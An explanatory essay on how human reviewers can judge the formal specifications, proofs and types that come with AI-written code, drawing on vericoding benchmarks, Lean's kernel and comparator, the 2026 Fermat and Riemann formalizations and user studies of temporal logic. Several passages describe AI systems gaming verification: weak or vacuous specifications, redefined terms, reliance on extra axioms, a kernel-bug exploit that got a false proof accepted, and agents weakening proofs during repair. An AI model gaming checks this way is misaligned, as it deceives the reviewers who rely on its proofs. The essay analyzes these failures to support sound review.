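# Can people read the specifications, proofs and types that come with AI-written code?

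## What does a reviewer have to read?

In code review, a second programmer reads a change to a program before it goes into use. The reviewer looks for mistakes, security holes and departures from what the team asked for, then approves the change or sends it back. Teams also run tests, which feed the program chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A test covers only the inputs that somebody thought of. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Vero* that tests and human review both catch failures that people anticipate but cannot rule out others.

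AI systems now write code faster than people can read it, and tests miss many of its errors. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model from Anthropic, try to fix 500 real issues from public Python projects. Its fixes passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of the issues. AI auditors then searched for inputs on which a passing fix behaved differently from the known correct one. Excluding the fixes for which they found such an input lowered the share to 58.2%. Some of those differences may be harmless, but the tests had caught none of them.

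Formal verification covers every input instead of a sample. The code comes with a formal specification, which states in a logical language what the program must do, and a formal proof that the program meets the specification. The proof is a chain of logical steps written as code, and a separate program, the proof checker, accepts or rejects it. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) coined the word *vericoding* in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* for the case where an AI model receives the specification and has to supply the code and the proof. The reviewer is given more text than before, but the hope is that she can leave most of it unread.

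### One sorting function

Suppose a team asks an AI system for a function that sorts a list of whole numbers, smallest first. The shortest text the reviewer gets is the type signature, the line that gives the function's name and the kinds of value it takes and returns. Here, it shows that the function takes a list of whole numbers and returns another. The compiler, which turns source code into something a machine can run, enforces this through a type system, a set of rules about how programs may use values. It would reject a sorting function that returned a date, but accept one that returned the list backwards or unchanged. Types in the language Rust express much more than this, but they would not catch an unsorted list either.

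For that she needs the specification. Chechik, Kang and colleagues, in *Specification Engineering*, the report of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, define formal specifications as mathematically precise descriptions of a system's behaviour or properties. They also record that the participants did not agree on what a specification is; some were ready to count nearly any software document, code included. Proof tools need a narrow sense, a statement precise enough for a machine to check code against it. Such a statement usually has two parts. A precondition fixes what must hold before the function runs, and a postcondition fixes what the function then guarantees when it ends. Here is a first attempt for sorting, in the notation of the language Dafny:

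```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
```

The word `ensures` opens a postcondition, and `|b|` is the length of the result. In English: take any two positions in the result, and the number at the earlier one is no larger than the number at the later one. That is what "in order" means, and the line is correct as far as it goes. But a function that throws its input away and returns an empty list satisfies it, since an empty list has no two positions to compare. So does a function that answers 1, 2, 3 to everything. A specification that wrong programs also satisfy is a weak specification. One more line repairs this one:

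```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset is a collection in which repetition matters but order does not, so the function must now return exactly the numbers it received, each the same number of times. If the specification said only that every number in `a` also occurs in `b`, and vice versa, a function that turned 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 would still pass.

AI models do produce trivial answers like the empty list. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of solutions that had passed the checker, they found trivial programs wherever a Dafny specification was weak. They rated those programs correct, and the programs did meet their specifications. They also screened for a cruder version, in which the postcondition is reduced to `ensures true`, a condition that every program meets.

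A bad precondition can also let wrong code meet a specification. Sorting needs no precondition. If someone adds `requires |a| <= 1`, a function that returns its input unchanged satisfies both postconditions, because a list with at most one number is always in order. Ma and colleagues call a specification admissible when its precondition allows every input that correct code should handle. With `requires |a| < 0`, any function meets the specification, because no list has a negative length. A theorem that is true only because its assumptions can never hold is called vacuous.

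The proof has to cover every possible list, which rules out checking them one at a time. One simple sorting method swaps the smallest number into first place, then the smallest of the rest into second place, and so on. Its proof relies on an invariant, a condition that stays true throughout the loop. The invariant has three parts: the numbers already in place are in order, none of them is larger than any number still waiting, and the whole list still holds the numbers it started with. Before the first round, no number is in place and the list is unchanged, so all three parts are true. Each round preserves the invariant, because the smallest waiting number is at least as large as every number already in place, and a swap neither adds nor removes anything. When the loop ends, the numbers in place are the whole list, so the invariant implies the two postconditions.

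How much of this anybody writes down depends on the tool. Five names come up again and again:

- Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant in one, and the focus of most current work on AI-written proofs.
- Rocq, until recently called Coq, is an older proof assistant, in which researchers verified the C compiler CompCert.
- Dafny is a programming language with room for specifications in the program text, and an automatic solver attempts the proof.
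- Verus adds specifications and invariants of the same kind to programs in Rust.
- SPARK is a restricted form of the language Ada, with a prover named GNATprove.

In Dafny, the author writes the sorting function's invariant into the loop and leaves the intermediate proof steps to the solver. In Lean, the author usually spells out the steps in a separate theorem. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark paper, divides both results into an implementation, a specification and a proof, but these are laid out differently. In Dafny and Verus, the proof hints are mixed in with the code, so the reviewer has to work out which lines belong to the specification and which only help the solver. Lean and Rocq check every step mechanically with what *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) describes as a small logical kernel, the core of the proof checker.

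### Where the machine stops

The compiler determines whether the sorting code respects its type signature, and the proof checker determines whether the code meets both postconditions on every list. Neither can determine whether those postconditions are what the team wanted. If the team wanted the largest number first, or wanted duplicates removed, the checker still accepts the wrong program, because the program meets the postconditions as written. According to Ma and colleagues, no tool will ever be able to guarantee that a formal specification matches an intention somebody expressed in ordinary language.

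A specification can also leave things out on purpose. The two lines about sorting, for example, don't mention speed. In *Vero*, where AI agents wrote code and proofs for whole projects, Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent used a simpler algorithm than the hard-to-verify one in the reference version. The simpler programs satisfied all the specifications and behaved correctly, but they were less efficient, which a reviewer who read only the specifications would not discover.

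A proof's trusted base is everything the proof takes for granted, which people must therefore check by other means. It consists of the specification, the definitions behind it (such as the definition of a multiset), the assumptions, the checker and the description of the hardware. It often also includes a formal model, which is a description of a program or machine in logic that people or AI systems prove theorems about. The projects in *SWE-Proof* are in Python, but the proof tools check code in their own languages, so each proof is about a rewritten version of the fix, with assumptions in place of the existing functions that the fix calls. Ma and colleagues compared the rewritten version with the original by running both on at least 100,000 generated inputs. For two of their three tools, this comparison needed another translation, which an AI agent wrote, and they call that translation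 the weakest link in their guarantee.

### Kleppmann's prediction

In *Prediction*, a blog post of 8 December, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues that once AI systems can write proofs that code is correct, "we wouldn't even need to bother looking at the AI-generated code any more", just as programmers do not look at the machine code that a compiler produces. For most software, he says, bugs now cost less than proofs. His example is seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system) that had 8,700 lines of C as of 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, or 23 lines of proof for each line of C. He makes a wild guess, as he calls it, that perhaps a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. If AI systems wrote them instead, he argues, the cost would collapse. Their failed attempts would do no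 harm, because the checker would reject invalid proofs and the system would try again.

If the claim is right, people don't have to read the code or the proof, but they still have to read the specification. Kleppmann writes that the difficulty becomes knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about, and that reading and writing specifications "still requires expertise and careful thought". He still considers the change progress, because a specification is much quicker to write than a proof. He can also imagine AI agents translating between formal and ordinary language, and he considers the risk of losing subtleties in translation manageable.

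A programmer can ignore machine code because she wrote the source code it came from, or can at least read it. In verified software the specification takes the place of the source, so the comparison with compilers holds only if somebody knows the specification as well as programmers know their source. If an AI system writes the specification and she reads only its English paraphrase, she has read neither the code nor the specification. An accurate paraphrase of the first, weak version of the sorting specification would be "the result is in order", and she could easily approve that without noticing that the specification is too weak.

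### How often the proofs succeed

The prediction also depends on AI systems being able to produce the proofs. Bursuc and colleagues, who had collected 12,504 specifications, made the largest measurement of this at the time. On most tasks, each AI model got five attempts and saw the error messages after each failure. Counting a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it, the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The highest score by a single model was 67.5% in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean.

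The Lean figure is now out of date. In May 2026 Yao retested 423 of the Lean tasks. Under the original procedure, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of them, hardly more than the 22.5% GPT-5 solved in 2025. Yao then let the model reason, keep its earlier attempts in view and search Lean's mathematical library. It solved 60.3% within ten calls and 95.0% within fifty. The newer model therefore improved little on GPT-5 until it could work at length with tools. The 95% does not carry over to the whole benchmark, because Yao left out the parts whose specifications were translated automatically from informal sources or came partly from public code collections.

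Other tests give different numbers. *AlgoVeri* tests models on 77 classical algorithms, with identical contracts in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and reports a 40.3% success rate in Dafny for Google's Gemini-3 Flash. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) uses C programs and the verifier VeriFast, and its AI models had to write the specifications too. Of 2,727 generated functions, 31.4% passed, and the rate rose from 24.6% to 39.9% as the input specification became more complete. A forum post, *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*, reports that a small AI model on a desktop computer solved 25 of 26 tasks in SPARK, but nobody else seems to have checked this result. A success rate for "verified code" means little unless the reader knows what the specifications demanded and who wrote them.

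Two benchmarks from the late summer of 2026 come closer to ordinary work. *Vero* consists of 43 projects with several modules each and 2,705 specifications, which the researchers fixed in advance and reviewed by hand. The best agent, running on GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but finished only 27 of the projects. Most of what it left unproved was in places where many proofs depend on a shared invariant that it had not found. This limits Kleppmann's forecast, though perhaps not for long, since the agents had 90 minutes per project and a longer budget improved results on the Lean tasks.

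*SWE-Proof* matters more for reviewers because the AI system it tested did worst at writing specifications, the job that Kleppmann leaves to people. When Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a correct formal specification, the share of issues it resolved rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. By their comparison, some of that gain, but less than half, came from the hint about which functions to change. The model gained nothing when it had to write its own specification first. In a separate trial, only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit by AI reviewers, and most of the rest failed because they left out behaviour that the issue required.

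### Three ways of reading

Whether people can do that job depends on what "reading" means. Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility*, reviewed 54 studies in which people read differently written versions of the same code. They define readability as what makes a program easier or harder for developers to read and apprehend, and they found three main ways of measuring it. In 45 studies (83.3%), researchers scored whether people answered questions or did a task correctly. In 30 (55.6%) they asked for people's opinions, and in 27 (50%) they measured how long people took. Nine studies relied on opinion alone, which Oliveira and colleagues call a clear threat to validity. Likewise, a reviewer's feeling that she has understood a specification is poor evidence that she has.

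Correct answers can be to very different questions, so it helps to separate three tasks in reading a specification. The easiest is following the text, which means explaining in one's own words what the `forall` line requires. Eighteen of the studies asked for explanations of this kind, but about program code. Predicting behaviour is harder, for example deciding whether the specification would allow 1, 2, 2 as the result for 2, 1, 2. Twenty-seven studies asked what a piece of code does or contains, and some of these questions asked people to predict its output. The last task is noticing that something is wrong or missing. The closest match is the ten studies that asked people to find and fix bugs.

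An audit, a person's check that the code or the statement proved about it is what the team wanted, needs this last skill. Someone can explain the first sorting postcondition correctly, predict whether each list she is asked about satisfies it, and still approve it because nobody asked her about the empty list. Bug-finding in ordinary code is only a rough guide even to this skill, because a bug is usually in code that someone wrote, while the weak sorting specification is wrong because a line is missing.

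*Vero* had experts review every specification by hand, and they still missed several errors. They found these later with help from the AI agents, which were allowed to submit a formal proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong. This catches specifications that demand too much, because the attempt to prove them fails and somebody looks for the reason. It misses specifications that demand too little, because they make the proof easier and the checker accepts it without a warning.

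## Does anyone need to read the proof?

Kleppmann expects that people won't read the proof or the code. His argument depends on how a proof assistant such as Lean checks proofs. In Lean, a theorem is a type, and a proof is an expression of that type. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. When a longer proof applies this function, Lean's kernel checks that the input is a proof of A and that the result is a proof of B. The kernel repeatedly applies a small set of such rules to work out the type of the whole expression, then compares that type with the theorem. The check is the same whether a person, a solver or an AI model built the expression, and however inelegant it is.

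So the program that has to be right is small. In a 2024 thread in the Lean community's chat archive, Henrik Böving put the kernel at "a couple of thousand lines of C++ code". Leonardo de Moura, who started Lean, lists a minimal kernel among its design aims, and wanted other people to be able to write their own checkers easily. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) compares proof systems by how many theorems they prove for a given sum, since "every accepted proof certifies equally". In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026), AI systems completed Lean proofs about cryptographic code. A checker is sound if it accepts only what follows from the axioms, and the paper says AI output "cannot compromise soundness" because the kernel checks each proof.

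The argument applies in full only to tools that have such a kernel. Dafny, Verus and SPARK turn the code and its specification into logical formulas and pass these to automatic solvers. The solvers are large programs that normally don't produce a proof another program could check. Anyone who relies on these tools also has to trust the translation and the solver.

### An objection from 1979

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues listen to the proof, referee it, retell it more simply and use the result in their own work without running into problems, not because the proof is formally correct. Proofs about programs would never go through this process, they argued, because nobody would read or pass on a long, dull proof that concerns only one program.

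The three did not think a machine could replace the missing readers. They imagined a programmer who submits a few hundred lines of code and gets back thousands of lines of proof and the word "verified". Even if the verifier had made no mistake, the programmer would not know how the program behaves outside the limits assumed in the specification. They also expected the specifications of real systems, unlike those of textbook algorithms, to be about as large as the systems themselves.

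The history of Fermat's Last Theorem supports them up to a point. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, and the lecture hall applauded. Readers found the flaw only later, when a reviewer's question two months into an intensive check exposed a gap that took Wiles a year to close. Some accepted proofs also have no reader who understands the whole argument. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Live Science, in *'Proof by intimidation'*, that some papers have 20 authors who each understand only their own part.

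Leslie Lamport answered the 1979 paper in a letter to the journal, saying that whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms is not a matter for a vote. He was right, but somebody still has to find out whether it follows. Robert Pollack considered how to do that in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998), using the example of a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which nobody had at the time. He granted that belief requires some personal experience of understanding, and that such a proof would be too long for anyone to read with confidence. He therefore divided the problem in two. A doubter can test mechanically whether a file is a correct derivation in a given logic, using a checker simple enough for her to understand. She still has to judge for herself whether the derived formula means what its author claims, by reading the statement and the definitions behind it. Pollack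 conceded that her belief would then depend partly on a physical machine having worked properly, which a proof on paper does not require.

De Millo and his co-authors were right that few people would read program proofs, but a proof can still be credible if people scrutinize the checker instead. Lean's developers reported more than 250,000 installations in a June 2026 presentation. When so many people use one kernel, and some of them attack or rewrite it, we have more reason to believe every proof it accepts. In *Social Processes, Program Verification and All That* (2009), Andrea Asperti, Herman Geuvers and Raja Natarajan defended the related view that proving is a social activity and that formal verification can be part of it.

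The complaint about the word "verified" is as strong as ever, because it concerns the half of Pollack's problem that no checker can solve. His account of the other half needs correcting, because few doubters will ever study a kernel, let alone write one. In practice, they rely on other people having done it.

### What acceptance depends on

A file that compiles in Lean does not necessarily contain a finished proof. The word `sorry` stands in for a missing step:

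```
theorem sort_ordered (a : List Int) : Ordered (sort a) := by
  sorry
```

Lean compiles a proof containing `sorry` with a warning, and later theorems can build on it. An author can also declare an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, and a false axiom makes it possible to prove anything. The command `#print axioms` reveals both by listing every assumption a proof depends on, including those it inherits from lemmas. An ordinary mathematical proof in Lean uses at most three standard axioms. One lets a proof treat equivalent statements as equal, another lets it pick an element from any collection known not to be empty, and the third concerns grouping objects that count as the same.

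The axiom report is short, easy to read and worth checking. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) gave AI agents 100 proof tasks from existing software projects. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the AI model Opus 5 at a high effort setting, solved all 100 under the benchmark's rules, but only 89 of the proofs rested on the standard axioms alone. The other 11 don't show that the agent cheated, since a proof can inherit an unfinished step from a lemma that was already in the project, or a result that compiled code calculated and the kernel never rechecked. But a reviewer who saw only the score wouldn't know that these proofs depended on more than the standard axioms.

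An axiom report doesn't show whether the theorem is the intended one. In Lean, `IsGreatest` means that a number belongs to a set and that nothing in the set exceeds it. Lwin describes a trick in which a file redefines the term to mean only that the number belongs to the set. The theorem then looks the same but is far easier to prove, and the axiom report doesn't reveal the change because definitions are not axioms. Freek Wiedijk had pointed out a related danger in *Pollack-Inconsistency* (2012), which is that some proof assistants could display a theorem in a way that misleads readers about what the assistant had checked.

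To use Lean's comparator tool, a person writes a short reference file that contains the intended statement without a proof. Comparator checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly this statement, with the same definitions, and uses only permitted axioms. It then runs the whole proof through the kernel again, because a Lean file can execute programs while Lean compiles it, and such a program could interfere with the checking. The person still has to get the reference file right, but it may be only one line long even if the proof has millions.

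That leaves the kernel. The standard one is written in C++, but anyone can run the same proof through others, including nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean. A public test site, the Lean Kernel Arena, runs the kernels on valid and invalid proofs and ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept. Lean4lean is less independent than some of the others because it derives directly from the C++ kernel, and according to the Arena's description, it probably shares some of that kernel's bugs.

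### The false result of July 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it, and so did nanoda, according to Machine Logic's blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?*. Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026 confirm that a kernel bug allowed a malicious program to get any statement accepted, even a false one, and that comparator offered no protection. Nanoda had an unrelated bug instead, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Lean's developers say they had a fix ready an hour after the report, in an account quoted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

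Six days earlier, Lean's developers had fixed another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not affect comparator. The notes to a later version of Lean list several soundness bugs. According to the notes, some of them do affect comparator unless an external checker such as nanoda also examines the proof.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument for a second kernel, which is that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. This is convincing for honest mistakes, because a mistaken proof would have to run into two different bugs by accident. It is less convincing for an AI system under pressure to get a proof accepted, because the system might search for bugs. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science that AI systems with a goal "will cheat like crazy" to reach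 it. The claim by Klaus and colleagues that AI output cannot compromise soundness therefore holds only as long as the kernel has no exploitable bug. Running several unrelated, up-to-date checkers makes an attack harder but not impossible.

A human reader might have done better in a short file, but the more important protection here was that the claim was sensational. A claimed disproof of the Collatz conjecture attracts experts within days. A false theorem saying that a billing program never charges a customer twice would not get that attention.

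### Two proofs too long to read

Pollack's imaginary example became real in August 2026, when AI agents running on Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

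The agents' platform checked each theorem separately, assuming the theorems it depended on. When the platform marked the last theorem as proved, a Claude agent told the team to say only that the proof was "pending the independent re-check". The next morning the team recompiled every theorem from source, and a day later it built them all as a single Lean project. That build fails if the final theorem depends on a `sorry` or on anything beyond the three standard axioms. It also derives the version of Fermat's Last Theorem already in Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics. The team then ran comparator, which confirmed the statement and replayed the proof through the kernel. Finally, the team ran a copy of nanoda with small speed patches, which Anthropic says leave its rules unchanged, and it accepted every declaration.

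Anthropic ran these checks on its own product, but it published the files, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat them. Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalise the same theorem, reviewed the result. In a comment that Anthropic published, he says the result proves the theorem from the axioms of mathematics alone, and that such AI-written proofs are now robust enough to build on. According to the AI-written proof's documentation, nobody has refereed the proof as mathematics.

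The agents also wrote thousands of intermediate statements and definitions, but nobody needs to check them. Some of the statements were false as written. One agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample before anyone had tried to prove the lemma. A bad definition, for example of a modular curve, could waste the agents' time, but it could not change what the last line means, because that line uses only whole numbers, addition and powers.

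The second proof is of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that nobody had proved before. It says that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, which has consequences for how the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with Claude. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he held back the written version, a machine-generated draft of more than 250,000 pages, because it was unreadable. He also admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

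Outsiders checked this proof. One day later, the Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, declared full confidence in it. TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*, a Slovak agency report based on the Associated Press, says they had confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann Hypothesis, that the code compiles, and that it proves that statement. Dozens of people had built the library independently and obtained the same proof file. Several checkers then examined this exported file instead of the source code, so that nothing malicious in the source could interfere. Mathlib already had a formal statement of the hypothesis from a project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so the wording did not have to come from the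 people or the AI system making the claim.

Press reports give more detail on individual checks. The Russian-language article *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that two comparison tools matched the five main theorems to their intended statements. TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also checked the axioms and that nanoda accepted 1,484,729 declarations. Lean4lean passed every module too, but this is weaker evidence than nanoda's result because Lean4lean shares ancestry with the standard kernel. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of the checks. On 22 November, a second run of the complete exported proof through the standard kernel was still in progress.

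Mathematicians have mostly talked about what comes next. James Maynard of Oxford put his confidence at "98 or 99 percent", according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*, but he said that establishing a theorem is different from explaining why it is true. Tao stressed how long it will take to absorb the work. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, a procedure similar to the one De Millo and his co-authors described.

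Both cases show that people can have good reason to believe a theorem whose proof they cannot read. But both are unusually easy cases, because the statements are short and rest on definitions that experts had studied before the proof existed. Yao and colleagues point out that a theorem about a program, by contrast, normally uses definitions that the project itself introduces. In the *Vero* projects, a reviewer who skips the proofs still has to read far more than a one-line statement about whole numbers.

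### Reasons to read a proof anyway

One reason to read a proof is to learn why the code works. The two postconditions of the sorting function from the previous section specify its result, but the loop invariant shows how the function reaches that result. A programmer who wants to speed up the loop has to know what her changes must preserve. She can learn this from the invariants and the statements of the main lemmas, without reading the thousands of small steps, and a good design document might help her even more. Even for mathematics, Anthropic says that a formal proof should not replace an explanation that people can follow. Its own Fermat proof is little help to a reader who wants such an explanation. The company removed the agents' comments before publication, and when asked to assess the result, Claude called it "not readable as mathematics".

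Proofs also need attention when they fail. The code may be wrong, the specification may be impossible to satisfy, or both may be right and the prover may just need a hint. The error message often looks the same in all three cases. Until recently, somebody had to go through the unfinished proof to find the cause, but AI agents are taking over this work too. The system that Yao and colleagues built includes an agent that examines failed attempts. It tries concrete values to see whether the goal is false, and if it finds no counterexample, it considers whether there is an easier way to prove the goal. If the specification is at fault, a person still has to decide what to do next, since only the people who wanted the program can say which requirement to give up.

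Proofs also need maintenance, because a proof that once passed may later fail even if nobody has touched the program. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes one such case. Ochem, chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells tools for SPARK, had seven years earlier proved some code for moving data securely between memory buffers. The code was still correct, but the latest prover could no longer prove it because its search methods had changed. Ochem knew how to repair the proof (find the failing checks, allow more time, add or adjust the intermediate assertions) and estimated that it would take him several days. An AI agent did it in about an hour with a few general hints. He then had the agent simplify the proof, which reduced the time limit the prover needed from 600 seconds to 120.

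This is one success on a small piece of code, reported by a company with an interest in the result. The case also favoured the agent, because the old code contained assertions showing why each part was correct, and Ochem supplied the blog post in which he had explained the proof. That explanation, written for people years earlier, was still useful to the agent.

On a larger scale, moving the Fermat proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed 7,620 of its 29,511 proof files (26%), and 5,672 files (19% of the total) needed individual repair. In its assessment, Claude also found that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files were copies of declarations from elsewhere in the project, so one fault can appear in many places. A team can't simply stay on the old version either, because the kernel repairs of July 2026 came in versions 4.32.1 and 4.32.2. A project that never upgrades relies on the faulty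 kernel in its daily builds, unless it also sends its proofs to a newer checker.

If agents can make such repairs with little effort, nobody has to read the proof to maintain it. But the easiest way to make a failing proof pass is to weaken what it proves, so after every repair the reviewer has to compare the preconditions, postconditions and definitions with the earlier ones, even if she ignores every other change.

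## How well do people understand formal specifications?

Comparing specifications after every repair protects a team only if the reviewer can tell a good one from a bad one. Researchers in formal methods have often assumed that people can. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched ten years of work on temporal logic, a family of languages for describing how things change over time. They found 25 papers that presented such specifications as interpretable by people, but none reported an experiment in which anyone except the authors tried to interpret one.

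### Does every permitted plan win?

Siu and colleagues ran an experiment with 62 adults recruited from the general public and from research groups in formal methods. Each participant saw a map of a capture-the-flag game and a specification that limited what the blue player could do. Blue wins by fetching a flag and bringing it home without running into a red player, and the red players never move. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, which attaches time limits to its statements. For example, `G[0,20]` means that something holds throughout steps 0 to 20, and `F[0,20]` means that it holds at least once during those steps.

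The participants had to decide whether every plan that obeys the specification wins the game. Suppose a specification requires only that blue reaches the flag within 20 steps and is home by step 40. A path straight through a red player can meet both requirements and still lose, so the specification is invalid, even though a path around the red players would obey it and win. Like the first sorting specification, it is too weak. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, that it allowed blue to lose, or that no plan could satisfy it.

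Participants got 13.6 of 30 cases right on average, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. This was better than the 33% expected from guessing at random among the three answers, but worse than the 50% expected from answering "valid" every time, since half of the specifications were valid.

More often than not, participants correctly accepted valid specifications but also accepted those that allowed blue to lose. Both effects were large (0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations). Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suspect that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. One such plan doesn't show that the specification rules out failure, which is what a reviewer needs to know.

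Participants who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and scores varied widely among the 13 most familiar with them. Those 13 were also very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. Unfamiliar symbols can't explain much of the difficulty. The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and participants preferred the English but were not significantly more accurate with it. The length of the specification had no significant effect either, at least between 17 and 49 symbols.

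The game was new to everyone, and most participants had learned the logic from a short tutorial, so 45% is not an estimate of how well professionals do at work. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) simplified the task in *STL*, a follow-up with 55 people. Blue now had to reach a target within 30 steps while keeping its distance from the red players. There were only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. The mean score was 65% after the researchers excluded eight people who had evidently given up.

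Hurley and colleagues also tested whether people do better if they have to work through examples. Two groups had to draw three permitted paths that win before answering "valid", or one permitted path that loses before answering "invalid". Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. The two groups scored 66% and 67%, which was not significantly better than the 62% scored by the group that drew nothing.

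In this experiment, people were not significantly worse at judging invalid specifications than valid ones. The tendency to approve is therefore not universal, and it may depend on the task or on the answers offered. But when a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it than people who rightly rejected it. They could evidently understand the rules well enough to draw correct examples and still miss the losing path. Some people who rejected an invalid specification did so because of a losing path that the specification actually forbade, so they were right by luck. One participant described a more promising approach, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and looking for any way it could get itself caught.

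### What "until" promises

The experiments with the game show that people misjudge specifications, but not exactly what they misunderstand. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied what people misunderstand about linear temporal logic, a simpler, related logic without clock times. Two of them had attended a research talk where a roboticist explaining the logic made a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They wondered how common such mistakes were, even among trained people.

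In ordinary English, "the doors stay locked until the train stops" only rules out the doors opening too early. If the train never stops and the doors stay locked forever, nobody would call the sentence false. In linear temporal logic, however, the formula `locked until stopped` is false in that case. `x until y` requires `y` to be true at some moment, now or later, and `x` to be true at every moment before then. The formula is therefore true only if the doors don't open too early and the train eventually stops. Logicians have a separate operator, weak until, for the everyday meaning. It is satisfied if either `x until y` is true or `x` stays true forever.

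About half of the 57 students in the second round of the study missed the requirement that `y` will happen, as did most of the 11 students in the fourth. Two of the 29 researchers in the third round also missed it, although each researcher saw only some of the questions. Other people mistakenly believed that `x` has to become false when `y` becomes true, so that the doors must unlock as soon as the train stops. The formula allows the doors to stay locked after the stop.

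A reviewer who misses the second claim in "until" thinks the specification requires less than it does. She may waste effort on it, but the proof checker will still require the code to satisfy both claims. It is more dangerous to think a specification requires more than it does. The formula `red => next(next(next(red)))` means that if a red light is on at the first moment, it is also on three steps later. Because it has no "always" at the front, it doesn't apply to any other starting moment. Several students and four of the researchers read it as applying at every moment, so they would have approved a much weaker specification than the one they had in mind.

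People also left out "always" when they wrote formulas, and this was the most common writing error in all three later rounds. If a writer omits the word and a colleague reads the formula as if it were there, they could agree about what the formula means and both be wrong.

Overall, people made far more errors in writing than in reading:

| Participants | Wrong when translating a formula into English | Wrong when translating English into a formula |
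|---|---|---|
| 57 students (2021) | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers (2021) | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students (2022) | 24% | 47% |

These rates are probably higher than for typical formulas, since Greenman and colleagues chose the questions that had produced the most revealing errors among 90 students in a first round. The difference between the columns is more informative. It gives some support for leaving the writing to AI systems and the reading to people, but the reading questions only tested whether people can follow a formula, not whether they notice that something is missing from it.

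The study also tested whether people can predict behaviour, by showing participants a sequence of states and asking whether it satisfied a formula. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers, right answers clearly outnumbered wrong ones in almost every group. The exception was the 11 students in the last round, on sequences that violated the formula. This fits the pattern from the capture-the-flag game, although the sample is small.

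In two of the three rounds, the students used a language that writes the operators as `always`, `eventually` and `until`, and they still made these errors. Familiar words make a formula easier to start reading, but readers also give them their everyday meanings.

### Older experiments with Z

Ordinary program contracts (a function's precondition and postcondition together) contain no "until". The specification language Z is closer to them in this respect. It uses set theory to describe a system's states and the operations that change them. Most experiments with Z are old, and most involved people with some training in it.

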